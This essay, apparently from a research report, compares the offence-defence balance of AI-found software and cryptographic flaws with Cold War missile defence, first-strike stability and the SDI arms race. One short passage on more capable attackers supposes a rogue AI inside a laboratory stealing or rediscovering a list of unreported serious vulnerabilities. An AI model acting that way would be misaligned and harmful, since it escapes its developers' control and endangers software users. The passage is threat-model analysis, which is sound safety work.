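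Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Human experts, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them. About 91 percent were real, though only 62 percent were as serious as the model had rated them.

Fixing these flaws went much more slowly. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives 97 patches for 1,596 disclosed flaws of every severity. These counts are early, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and they may be too low, because some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

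Companies patched their own code faster than open-source projects did. Customers using Claude Security, a scanning tool, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They could assign their own programmers to the repairs, while open-source projects usually rely on volunteers. Anthropic later decided to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and distributing the patches.

### Why patching matters more than discovery

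In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a flaw is useless to attackers once the defender has found it. The result changes if the defender fixes only one in seven of the flaws it finds, which is roughly the ratio of 75 to 530. The attacker then ends up with about 10 usable flaws when both sides make an effort of 10, 46 at an effort of 50, and 78 at 90, where the original formula gives nine. At that rate of fixing, more effort on both sides never starts to favour the defence. In this version of the model, it does so only if the defender fixes more than half of the flaws it finds.

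A patch protects users only once they install it. Until then, a published patch can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong. If a clinic takes 20 days to install updates and attackers need 30 days to turn a patch into a working attack, the clinic installs it in time. If AI cuts those 30 days to two, the clinic is exposed for 18 days, even though nobody has found a new flaw.

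Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, strained the patching system in October 2026. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that security researchers found worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026, a team at Calif used AI to build attacks that worked. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that OpenAI also helped find the flaws.

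The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them to everyone on October 21. The secret largely held, and the wave of mass hacking Whittaker had expected did not follow. Governments and companies briefly took dozens of websites offline to install the update.

OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did, but this is less clear from other reports. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out. *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded one four days before the patches but could not tell whether it would have worked. Whittaker suspects that some highly skilled attackers had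 either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. He also thinks the world got lucky because these flaws were hard to exploit, and that patching the remaining servers will take some time.

Those servers show why Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run result may not help everyone. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result matters in practice only if defenders invest. Leading technology companies do, but a small charity with a ten-year-old website may not know that its site runs PHP.

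*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who chooses how much to spend on finding flaws and how much on responding to break-ins, knowing that the attacker will adapt. When attacks were cheapest, the defender did best by spending all its extra money on faster response. Quick repairs kept intruders from staying long, even when attacking was still profitable. If AI makes attacks cheaper, defenders may therefore benefit more from speeding up repairs than from adding another scanner.

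### Weaknesses in the codes themselves

Besides mistakes in programs, which programmers can patch, AI has found weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard, had come through two years of expert review and was supposed to resist even quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and $100,000 to find the attack, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this type of cryptography. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of nearly 70 million.

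Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery helped defenders by exposing the weakness before anyone relied on it. Claude also sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. The model took a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. Attackers can often skip this checking, because they can confirm that an attack works by using it to break in.

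Several AI models can break cryptographic schemes. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in a test of 191 cryptographic tasks, five models broke 65 to 86 percent of the easier schemes and between six and 12 full-strength ones.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. But the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in a notice quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both descriptions could be right if very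 few people can exploit the weaknesses today.

The companies reported their findings to the American government and are now replacing the affected cryptography in their own systems. This takes much longer than installing an ordinary patch, because both ends of a connection have to support the new method. Even after bringing their plans forward by years, Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. If the weaknesses affect encryption, the replacement won't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too.

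### Biology has no software update

The case for defence is strongest where people can copy a fix. Once someone has repaired PHP, every server can have the repair at almost no cost, but nothing similar exists for the human body. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December, after trials. Vaccinating much of the world took far longer. AI could speed up the design and still save very little time overall.

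Having a more capable AI model than the attacker may sometimes help a defender little, because there may be no good defense to design. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable AI for predicting proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model had developed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, but two of the conditions behind their result look doubtful for such attacks. The first is that the defender can block each line of attack almost completely. A patch closes the software flaw it targets, but a drug may save only some patients. The second is that the defender can cover every line of attack with enough investment. A program has a finite number of flaws, but nobody has a list of every pathogen that someone could make.

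Some protections, such as masks and better ventilation, reduce the spread of many airborne diseases without anyone needing to know the pathogen in advance. These measures are closer to hardening than to patching. A government has to buy the equipment and install air filters building by building, so an AI that designs a better filter can't protect a city overnight.

### Facing a more capable attacker

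All this evidence comes from people using current models, and a superhuman attacker might notice flaws that no defender's tool can detect. If 20 of a program's 100 flaws were of this kind, the defender could find only the other 80, however much it spent, and an attacker who could find all 100 would always have 20 zero-days. PHP and HAWK are mild examples, since human experts had examined both and missed the attacks that AI later helped to find.

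Proofs should hold up better. If a proof shows that no input under 64 megabytes can crash a program, a smarter attacker won't find one that does. But the attacker could still look for a fault in the processor or persuade an employee to share a password. Proofs and patches also do little about an intruder already inside the system, which is the problem hunter/killer AI would have to solve.

Defenders could also lose their head start. Project Glasswing helped them because they had a model that attackers lacked, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best ones. A rogue AI might itself be a laboratory's newest model, while most defenders were still using an older one. It might also have access to the laboratory's records. In May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to the people who could fix them. A rogue model inside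 the company could have tried to steal that list or found many of the flaws again on its own.

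## Why can a defence make a first strike more tempting?

Unlike most software patches, a missile defence can frighten another country even if it only shoots down missiles, because it may weaken the retaliation that country relies on to deter a first strike. But some defences make a first strike less tempting, as a small invented example shows.

### Two hundred launchers on each side

Suppose two hostile countries each have 200 missiles in underground silos. Each missile carries five warheads, so each country has 1,000 warheads. One country attacks first, using 400 warheads to aim two at every enemy silo, and destroys 90 percent of the silos. The victim has 20 missiles left and can retaliate with 100 warheads. The attacker still has 600.

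Either government could be the attacker, so each has to compare going first with going second. If it goes first, it faces 100 warheads. If it waits, it faces 600 if the other side attacks and none if it doesn't. In his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, Glenn Kent, an American air force general who later worked at RAND, calculates the expected harm from waiting by multiplying the harm from going second by the probability that the enemy will attack. In the example, waiting looks worse than striking once that probability passes one in six, because a sixth of 600 is 100.

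Now suppose that both countries put interceptors around their cities that can stop 80 warheads. The retaliation falls from 100 warheads to 20, but the attacker's reserve falls only from 600 to 520. Going first still spares a country 500 warheads. But a country that goes first now faces only 20, so going first looks better than waiting once its government puts the chance of an enemy attack above 4 percent. In a bad crisis, one ambiguous radar signal might raise the government's estimate above that level.

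Interceptors around cities are an area defence, which shields cities or a whole country, whereas a point defence shields a particular target, such as a missile silo. Suppose each country moves its 80 interceptors to its silos and assigns two to a silo. Each pair stops the two warheads coming at its silo, so 40 silos survive. Of the other 160 silos, one in ten survives, which adds 16. The victim can now retaliate with 280 warheads from 56 silos, so striking first would look better to a government only if it thought an enemy attack was almost as likely as not.

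| Defence on both sides | Warheads faced after striking first | Warheads faced after being struck first | Chance of enemy attack above which striking first looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 600 | 17% |
| 80 interceptors around cities | 20 | 520 | 4% |
| 80 interceptors around silos | 280 | 600 | 47% |

The same 80 interceptors make a first strike more tempting if they guard cities and less tempting if they guard missile silos. Interceptors around cities work best against an enemy whose forces have already been badly damaged, which gives their owner a reason to strike first. Those around silos help the missiles survive a first strike, so an attacker has less to gain from one.

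Silo defence is also easier, because a country can accept losing most of its silos but not most of its cities. An attacker that knew which 40 silos had interceptors could cancel all 80 interceptors by sending two extra warheads to each of those silos. But if the interceptors could cover any silo, the defender could wait to see the attack and then concentrate on saving 20 silos. The attacker would have to send about four warheads to every silo to get the retaliation back down to roughly 100 warheads. That would use 800 warheads and leave it only 200.

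Real systems don't always fit one type. The American Sentinel system of the late 1960s was meant to protect cities against a Chinese attack and some American missiles against a Soviet one. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in *A Case For Missile Defense* (1969), judged it rather better at protecting missiles than cities. A Soviet planner would have had to guess which of the two it would protect in a war.

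### What the example leaves out

Submarines make the biggest difference. If each country also had 400 warheads hidden at sea, the side that struck first would face 500 warheads and the side that waited would face 1,000. City defences that stopped 80 warheads would reduce these numbers to 420 and 920. The chance of attack above which striking first looked better would fall only slightly, from 50 percent to 46 percent.

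Like the Peacekeeper, the missiles in the example are tempting targets because each carries several warheads. If every missile carried one warhead, an attacker would use two missiles to destroy an average of 0.9, and so would disarm itself faster than its enemy. *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997) modelled two sides with up to 1,000 missiles each and found that stability rose as the number of warheads per missile fell. With one warhead per missile, a side that struck first ended up about as badly off as one that struck second.

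The example assumes that interceptors never miss and that the victim's missiles stay in their silos until the attack arrives. The victim could instead launch them on warning, before they were destroyed. This would restore its ability to retaliate, but a false alarm could then start a war.

Leaders may not reason this way. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to two American presidents, wrote in 1969 that real leaders would see even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as the result of "a catastrophic blunder". Such a leader would be no more tempted to strike first if 20 warheads would land in return than if 100 would. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) modelled how leaders might think instead of assuming that they calculate. In that model, fatalism could push leaders towards a first strike even when the calculation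 did not favour one.

Bundy's point is strong when the alternative to striking first is peace, but weaker when a leader believes the other side is about to attack. Even a country that wants no war can then feel what the economist Thomas Schelling, whose work Kent drew on, called "the fear of being a poor second for not going first".

### A single number for temptation

In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) at RAND tried to measure how much the forces themselves added to the danger. They defined first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. Kent considered it one part of crisis stability, which also includes stress and mistaken intelligence, factors he did not think anyone could quantify.

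The following year, Kent and David Thaler introduced an index in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*. They first calculated what a nuclear war would cost each side:

damage suffered + 0.3 × (1 − damage inflicted)

Damage is the fraction of a country's people, industry and other valued assets that the war destroys. The 0.3 expresses an assumption that each side cares more about protecting itself than about hurting its enemy. The index is then:

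(US cost of striking first / US cost of striking second) × (Soviet cost of striking first / Soviet cost of striking second)

An index of 1 means neither side does better by striking first, and an index of 0 means at least one side could avoid all losses by doing so.

For the 200 launchers, suppose every ten warheads that arrive destroy 1 percent of what a country values. Without defences, the side that strikes first suffers 10 percent damage and inflicts 60 percent, so its cost is 0.22 and the other side's is 0.87. The ratio of the first cost to the second is the same for both countries, and squaring it gives an index of about 0.06. City defences lower the index to 0.04, and silo defences raise it to 0.24.

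Other formulas can give different results. Canavan notes that analysts could subtract one cost from the other instead of dividing, and that some Russian analyses used only the cost of striking second. Subtraction makes the city defences in this example look harmless, because the difference is 0.65 with or without them. The cost of striking second alone makes them look slightly beneficial, because it falls from 0.87 to 0.81, but Canavan found that using this measure led to logical inconsistencies. Division seems the best choice for a crisis, because the ratio corresponds to how sure a government must be of an enemy attack before it prefers to strike. All three measures favour silo defences, so that result is more reliable than the one for city defences.

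Kent used the index to compare forces, and some results surprised him. Sending submarines to sea in a crisis raised the index because it left the enemy fewer targets, even though it looks like preparation for war. Cutting arsenals could lower the index if the cuts removed the weapons most likely to survive an attack. Hiding extra missiles in violation of a treaty could even be stabilising, though Kent's team decided not to emphasise that finding.

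### The case for defence

Many supporters of missile defence thought this arithmetic left out the obvious moral point that defence saves lives. At a London news conference in February 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, conceded that an anti-missile system might cost more than offensive weapons, but said "its purpose is not to kill people but to save human lives", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ride a Crooked Mile in Space*. In *On Libya, Antimissile Defense, as Well as Other Autobiographical Events*, the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2023) remembers a sceptic asking him, somewhat sarcastically, how anyone could forbid defence.

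Kosygin's government was less committed than he sounded. Timerbaev reports that almost a year earlier the government had told its ambassador in Washington to explore a deal limiting both missile defences and offensive weapons. Raymond Anderson, reporting from Moscow for the New York Times, wrote that Western diplomats believed Kosygin had left for London still undecided about how to answer a letter from President Johnson.

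The American strategist Donald Brennan made the moral argument more fully in *For the ABM* (Brennan, 1969), which called on both superpowers to build large defences that would save lives, instead of smaller ones that protected the missiles holding those lives hostage. In *Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972), he compared the existing policy to a deal in which each superpower let the other bury nuclear mines under its cities. He argued that most citizens would revolt at such a deal, though its effect would be much the same as the policy's. The strategist Fred Iklé described the policy as resting on "the mass killing of hostages", as quoted in The Atlas Society's *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense*.

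In a televised speech on March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan imagined a world where defences had made missiles "impotent and obsolete" (National Institute for Public Policy, *From the Archive*, 2023). His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research programme to find out whether technology could achieve this.

Defenders of the existing policy, known as assured destruction, replied that a terrible enough threat would never have to be carried out. Brennan did not trust deterrence that much. He cited Pentagon estimates that certain nuclear wars in the mid-1970s would kill 120 million Americans, and that defences costing $10 billion to $20 billion could cut this to between 10 million and 40 million. On those figures, a defence that limited deaths to 40 million would increase expected American deaths only if it made war more than three times as likely. If it limited deaths to 10 million,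 the threshold would be 12 times. This is a serious argument, and an index of first-strike temptation does not answer it, because the index does not measure how likely a crisis is.

Brennan and his co-authors also replied that a country able to defend its cities would presumably defend its missiles too, so its enemy would gain little by attacking them first. The 200-launcher example supports this. If both countries had 80 interceptors around their cities and another 80 around their silos, the side that struck first would face 200 warheads and the side that waited would face 520. Striking first would look better only if the chance of an enemy attack were above 38 percent, compared with 17 percent when neither side had any defence.

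Some of their other strategic arguments are stronger than others. Defences could stop an accidental launch and prevent a country with a few dozen missiles from threatening a superpower. They could also make disarmament easier, since a few hidden missiles matter less to a country that can shoot down hundreds. The argument that political hostility causes arms races, and that weapons are only a symptom, is weaker. It is true of Canada, which ignores American missiles, but it has little bearing on two countries that are already hostile.

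Even a defence that lets some missiles through could help by complicating an attack. It can protect cities that are not attacked, as Dyson joked, because an attacker who sends extra missiles to overwhelm New York's defences has fewer left for other places. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* went further and called the lack of defences the root of crisis instability, because leaders with only offensive weapons might panic and use them.

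The disagreement was partly about politics. Jerome Wiesner, a leading opponent of missile defence who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, accepted that defences might be "a good buy" if both sides froze their offensive forces. He doubted that they would. He expected that as the other side's defences improved, people would argue that their country needed more missiles to guarantee deterrence. Brennan's estimates of lives saved assumed that Soviet forces would stay the same size, which Wiesner thought unlikely.

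### Nitze's criteria

Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, tried to set conditions under which the United States could build defences without making this problem worse. In February 1985, he said a defence had to be feasible, survivable and cost-effective at the margin (Arms Control Wonk, 2010).

Survivability matters mainly for crisis stability. A defence that depends on a few radars or satellites is useful mostly to the country that strikes first, because it may collapse if the enemy attacks those sites first. In the 200-launcher example, if the attacker's city defences work but its strike blinds the other country's radars, the attacker faces 20 warheads while the victim faces all 600. Striking first would then look better than waiting if a country put the chance of enemy attack above 3 percent, compared with 4 percent when both countries' city defences keep working.

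Cost-effectiveness at the margin matters more for arms-race stability. It means that adding to the defence costs less than adding the missiles needed to overcome it. If $1 billion of interceptors can cancel $2 billion of missiles, a rival that tries to keep up will run out of money first and may give up. If the costs are reversed, the rival can build more missiles.

In 1964, by contrast, limiting the damage from additional Soviet missiles cost far more than building them. Kent led a Pentagon study of ways to limit the damage from a Soviet attack, such as fallout shelters, interceptors and strikes on Soviet missiles. He estimated that $28 billion, including $12.8 billion for missile defence, could keep 70 percent of Americans alive. If the Soviet Union then built more missiles, the United States would have to spend about $2 for every Soviet dollar to stay at 70 percent, and probably $6 to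 stay at 90 percent. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, concluded that the United States would probably lose this race and should avoid it.

By 1985, supporters of SDI thought that technology had changed these ratios. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that Soviet countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics claimed. This may have been true, but Nitze's criterion required supporters to prove it, and they were comparing the costs of unbuilt weapons and untried countermeasures.

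Some of his colleagues suspected that he wanted to trade SDI away for an arms agreement, according to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of his biography. He planned for the superpowers to cut offensive weapons deeply over ten years and then move together to a world that relied more on defences. In a private note in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, wrote that reconciling SDI with deep cuts was "a difficult point in our own thinking", while the Soviets were saying that SDI would force them to build more missiles.

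### The dangerous middle

A defence can make a first strike more tempting when it is too weak to stop a full attack but strong enough to stop retaliation with the weapons that survive a first strike. Two countries with no defences can destroy each other whoever strikes first, and neither could destroy the other if both had perfect defences.

In the 200-launcher example, a first strike becomes more tempting once each country has 100 interceptors around its cities. The side that strikes first can then stop all 100 retaliatory warheads, while the side that waits faces 500. Until a country has 1,000 interceptors, enough for every warhead its rival owns, it can be sure of surviving only if it strikes first.

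Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, studied this problem with larger forces. Kent's memoir gives a case in which each superpower can stop 3,800 warheads. The Soviet Union strikes first, sending 5,000 accurate warheads at American silos that hold 2,000 warheads. Of the Soviet warheads, 1,200 get through, and 800 of the American warheads in silos survive. With another 3,000 on submarines, the United States can retaliate with 3,800 missile warheads, and the Soviet defences stop them all. If the United States had struck first with all 5,000 of its missile warheads, 1,200 would have got through.

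Kent called this "conditional survival", because the Soviet Union could survive only if it struck first. The United States had no such option in this case. It had too few accurate warheads to get any through to the Soviet silos, so 3,200 Soviet warheads would have penetrated its defences in reply. Identical defences affected the two countries differently because their missiles were different.

Kent and Thaler plotted their stability index for the forces of about 1989. Stability was fairly high when neither side had defences and when both had very strong ones. It was lowest in between, in what Kent called a "sinkhole", where American defences could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and Soviet defences about 2,000 to 5,000. When Kent explained this to a senior SDI official, the official pointed near the lowest point on the chart and said that this was where they wanted to be.

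The index was also fairly high when only one side had a strong shield. The protected country would be safe whether or not it struck first, and the other would be ruined either way, so neither had a reason to strike first. But a country with a shield might attack or bully others simply because it can, so few people in the unprotected country would have called this stable. The index misses this danger because it measures only the temptation to strike first. Wilkening and Watman (1986), in *Strategic defenses and first-strike stability*, were working on defences at RAND at the same time, and Kent says that exchanges with their team improved his analysis.

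Kent and DeValk found a way for both sides to build defences without either gaining much by striking first, even halfway through the build-up. Both would have to make their missiles and defences very hard to destroy. Bombers could also help, because they could retaliate even if defences stopped the missiles. But with the forces of the 1980s, the United States would have had to build its defences at nearly twice the Soviet rate. Although Nitze's plan called for a cooperative transition, it is hard to imagine Soviet leaders agreeing to let the United States build so much faster.

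Governments would also have had to build up their defences without knowing exactly how good the other side's were. *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense* (Sankaran, 2025) quotes McNamara saying in 1967 that it did not make "much difference what the evidence indicates" about Soviet defences. He thought American planners had to assume even a limited system might become a highly capable one. A country that plans this way will react well before its rival's defences are good enough to make a first strike tempting.

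In *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984), the political scientist Charles Glaser argued that peace would be fragile even if both sides had perfect shields. A modest improvement in one side's forces changes little while both have thousands more warheads than they need. But if neither can land a single warhead, the first to find a way through gains an enormous advantage, so both have strong reasons to keep looking.

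A thin defence, meant only for small attacks, may be safer than a mid-sized one. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences built to compete with the other superpower's missiles would generally erode stability. But they thought some level of thin defence might handle accidental launches and attacks by third countries without eroding it. The first phase of SDI seemed to exceed that level.

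Whether a defence is thin depends on its radars as well as its number of interceptors. Near the end of the Cold War, Kent helped assess how much 200 Soviet interceptors would weaken an American attack on 1,000 targets. If forward radars showed where each warhead was heading, the interceptors could protect the most valuable targets and reduce the damage by 32 percent. Without those radars, and with 800 decoys among the warheads, they could reduce it by just under 9 percent. Kent recommended banning the radars and limiting the interceptors to a few hundred.

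A defence's location can also matter. In *Controlling Instabilities Caused by Rogue Governments*, Kent (1997) proposed stationing interceptors on ships near countries such as North Korea to hit missiles soon after launch. Ships there would do little to shield American territory from Russia, however fast their interceptors were. But the United States could move the ships closer to home, and Sankaran reports that it has since considered using interceptors designed for regional defence to protect its own territory.

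## What did missile defence do to the arms race?

Missile defences led rivals to develop new weapons, but arms makers also used the defences to justify projects they already wanted. Before either superpower had a working defence, American officials expected an arms race. Sankaran quotes a 1957 advisory panel, the Gaither Committee, which foresaw an endless series of "technical moves and counter-moves". New missiles often followed new defences, but that alone is weak evidence that the defences prompted them, because a rival might have built the missiles anyway. Records of why a government chose a weapon are better evidence than its leaders' speeches, but only some of those records are public.

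### Moscow's interceptors and American warheads

In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union began building a ring of nuclear-tipped interceptors around Moscow. It planned 128 launchers and had 64 in place by the early 1970s. It was also building a line of air defence sites in the north-west, and American intelligence analysts argued for years about whether these could shoot down missiles too. The sites turned out to hold anti-aircraft weapons.

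Sankaran describes how American planners prepared for a "greater than expected" threat, meaning a Soviet missile defence better than even the highest estimates of American intelligence. Their main answer was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which allows one missile to send several warheads to different targets. An interceptor can usually stop only one warhead, so a missile carrying ten warheads forces the defender to fire at least ten interceptors. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told the Senate in 1968 that the United States had acquired MIRVs to stay ahead of all the "possible things that we can imagine they might do".

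This caution produced a very large arsenal. Sankaran cites two former Pentagon officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who calculated that by the late 1960s American forces could destroy half of the Soviet population and 80 percent of Soviet industry. The Pentagon had decided that being able to destroy a fifth of the population and half of the industry would be enough to deter an attack. The United States kept about 1,700 long-range missiles through the 1970s, but the number of separately aimed warheads on them rose to roughly 7,000.

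Foster ran the research, so his testimony is good evidence that Soviet defences mattered. But engineers had started work on MIRVs before anyone knew much about the Moscow system. The air force wanted to hit more targets, and McNamara liked MIRVs because they helped him refuse its requests for more missiles. The political scientist Ted Greenwood, who studied the programme in the 1970s, concluded that MIRVs succeeded because they gave almost every faction something it wanted. After a treaty capped Soviet defences in 1972, the United States kept installing MIRVs for years. Soviet defences therefore helped start the programme, but other interests were enough to keep it going.

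Britain's reaction is easier to trace. British planners thought a credible deterrent had to be able to destroy Moscow, but a British submarine on patrol carried only 48 warheads, three on each of its 16 missiles. The 64 interceptors around Moscow could have stopped enough of them to defeat a British attack, though they could have done little against an American one. In the 1970s, Britain secretly spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade that replaced one warhead on each missile with decoys to help the rest get past the interceptors.

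### Sentinel and the Chinese threat

In a September 1967 speech in San Francisco, McNamara argued against a large missile defence against the Soviet Union. He warned of an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each superpower's preparations would prompt the other to build more. Then he announced that the United States would build Sentinel, a thin defence against China.

China had tested a hydrogen bomb three months earlier, but it did not deploy a missile that could reach most of the United States until the early 1980s. President Johnson's more immediate problems were that Congress and the military chiefs wanted a missile defence, the Soviet Union was building one, and Republicans could attack him over the issue in the 1968 election. China gave him a reason to build a defence without claiming that it could stop a Soviet attack.

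Sentinel was thin mainly by comparison with what the army wanted. It was to have roughly 700 interceptors at a time when the Soviet Union had about 720 land-based missiles that could reach the United States. The Soviet force was growing quickly, and many of the interceptors would have been in the wrong place to meet an attack, but a Soviet planner could hardly ignore them. McNamara himself warned that "pressures will develop to expand it into a heavy Soviet-oriented ABM system". (ABM stands for anti-ballistic missile.)

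The system changed even sooner than he might have expected. People living near Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to nuclear interceptors being based nearby, and in March 1969 President Nixon moved most of the planned sites away from cities. He renamed the system Safeguard and kept Sentinel's types of interceptor and radar, but its main purpose was now to protect American missile silos from a Soviet attack. In 18 months, a defence against China had become mostly a defence against the Soviet Union, although it was less of a threat to Soviet retaliation because it mainly protected silos rather than cities.

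There is little evidence that Sentinel affected Soviet weapons. The Soviet missile build-up was well under way before McNamara's speech, and no known Soviet weapon began as a response to Sentinel. The system may have had more effect on diplomacy. In June 1968, days after the Senate voted to fund it, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on missile defences, and supporters of missile defence have often credited Sentinel. But according to Timerbaev, the Soviet government had told its ambassador to explore such a deal in 1966, so Sentinel could at most have hurried it towards talks it already wanted.

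### The treaty that capped defences

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 allowed each superpower two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 amendment cut the limit to one area. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States built a single Safeguard site in North Dakota. In October 1975, the day after the site became fully operational, the House of Representatives voted to close it.

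The treaty also banned any defence of a whole country, along with testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. This rule mattered because a large radar took years to build and was easy to see from a satellite. If one side began to prepare a nationwide defence, the other would have years to respond before the defence worked, so it would not need to build missiles on suspicion alone.

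A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads. Both countries kept adding warheads, and the Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s. Capping defences removed one reason to build more offensive weapons and kept small arsenals such as Britain's useful, but it did not stop the offensive race. Nobody can know how many more missiles each side would have built without the treaty, but neither built a nationwide defence in the 30 years it lasted.

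The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who had supported Safeguard, argued in 1974 that there had been no arms race of the kind McNamara described. If each side had been overreacting to the other, American officials would have overestimated Soviet forces and spent more and more to match them. He compared the Pentagon's forecasts with what the Soviet Union deployed and found that the forecasts of Soviet missiles were usually too low from the early 1960s on. American spending on strategic weapons, adjusted for inflation, had also fallen well below its 1950s level.

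These findings count against the idea of an automatic spiral, but they are less informative about defences. American planners could underestimate Soviet missiles and still deliberately overestimate Soviet interceptors, as the "greater than expected" standard required. Spending is also a poor measure of this race. MIRVs were a relatively cheap way to add warheads, so the United States could add thousands while its strategic budget stayed low. Wohlstetter was right that the superpowers did not simply copy each other's totals, but the United States did react to Soviet defences through the design of its missiles.

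Herbert York, who held Foster's job before him, blamed the arms race partly on "a sort of technological exuberance". Sankaran's example is missile accuracy. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent decades improving navigation instruments, and would have been equally willing to improve them for airliners. The air force paid for the work because it wanted to hit Soviet missiles. The greater accuracy made Soviet leaders fear a first strike, but no senior American official had considered beforehand how it would affect strategic stability.

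### Star Wars in the Soviet archives

Reagan's SDI is the best-documented case, largely because Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the Soviet defence industry, kept copies of official papers. Podvig (2017) used them in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* to trace how the Soviet government responded.

Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States in public of trying to take away their ability to retaliate, but they were slower to act in private. The commission in charge of military industry held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with Reagan's proposal. A group of experts under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov later advised that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

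Soviet weapons designers were more enthusiastic, because an American programme was a good argument for funding a Soviet one. In July 1985, they won approval for two large packages of research. One covered defences on the ground, including short-range interceptors to protect missile silos. The other covered space weapons, as well as the Mir space station and virtually every satellite and launcher then in development. Podvig thinks the industry probably combined these projects to secure money for all of them.

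Many of the most important projects in these packages were older than SDI. The space laser Skif, for example, dated from 1976. The government also committed only to having the technology ready by 1995 in case it needed to deploy the defences. Podvig concludes that the response probably didn't measurably strain the Soviet economy, which is strong evidence against the popular story that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union.

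Skif also shows that Soviet leaders could put arms control ahead of the designers' plans. The 1985 decision required the designers to launch a test spacecraft quickly, even if it was little more than a mock-up. By early 1987, Soviet leaders were more worried about spoiling their negotiations with the United States, and they cancelled the experiments that resembled weapons tests. The spacecraft took off that May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

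The Soviet government had meanwhile turned to cheaper ways of beating a shield. In October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, failed to agree on deep cuts at a summit in Reykjavik because Reagan would not limit SDI. Two days later, the Soviet leadership asked for faster work on countermeasures. One programme, approved in 1987, would have given missiles faster-burning engines, leaving defences less time to hit them, and made the missiles spin so that a laser could not keep heating the same spot. Designers also studied a large missile with eight separate second stages, which would have given the defence eight targets early in its flight. Another programme concentrated on destroying the American satellites.

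Most of these projects used proven technology and were fairly cheap. The Soviet government deployed none of the missile countermeasures from the main 1987 programme, because it had planned to use them only if arms talks failed or the United States left the 1972 treaty. According to Podvig, having such plans made Soviet leaders confident enough to negotiate cuts in their missiles even though SDI continued. He also thinks that without those negotiations the two countries would have entered another round of the arms race, whether or not SDI worked.

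The archives therefore support part of the action-reaction theory. SDI led the Soviet Union to design ways of defeating it and made the negotiations harder, but the Soviet Union did not build hundreds of extra missiles to overwhelm a shield that had not been built. It reacted much faster to American anti-satellite weapons. In November 1984, two weeks after the second American test of such a weapon, the Soviet government ordered a similar rocket for its MiG-31 fighter.

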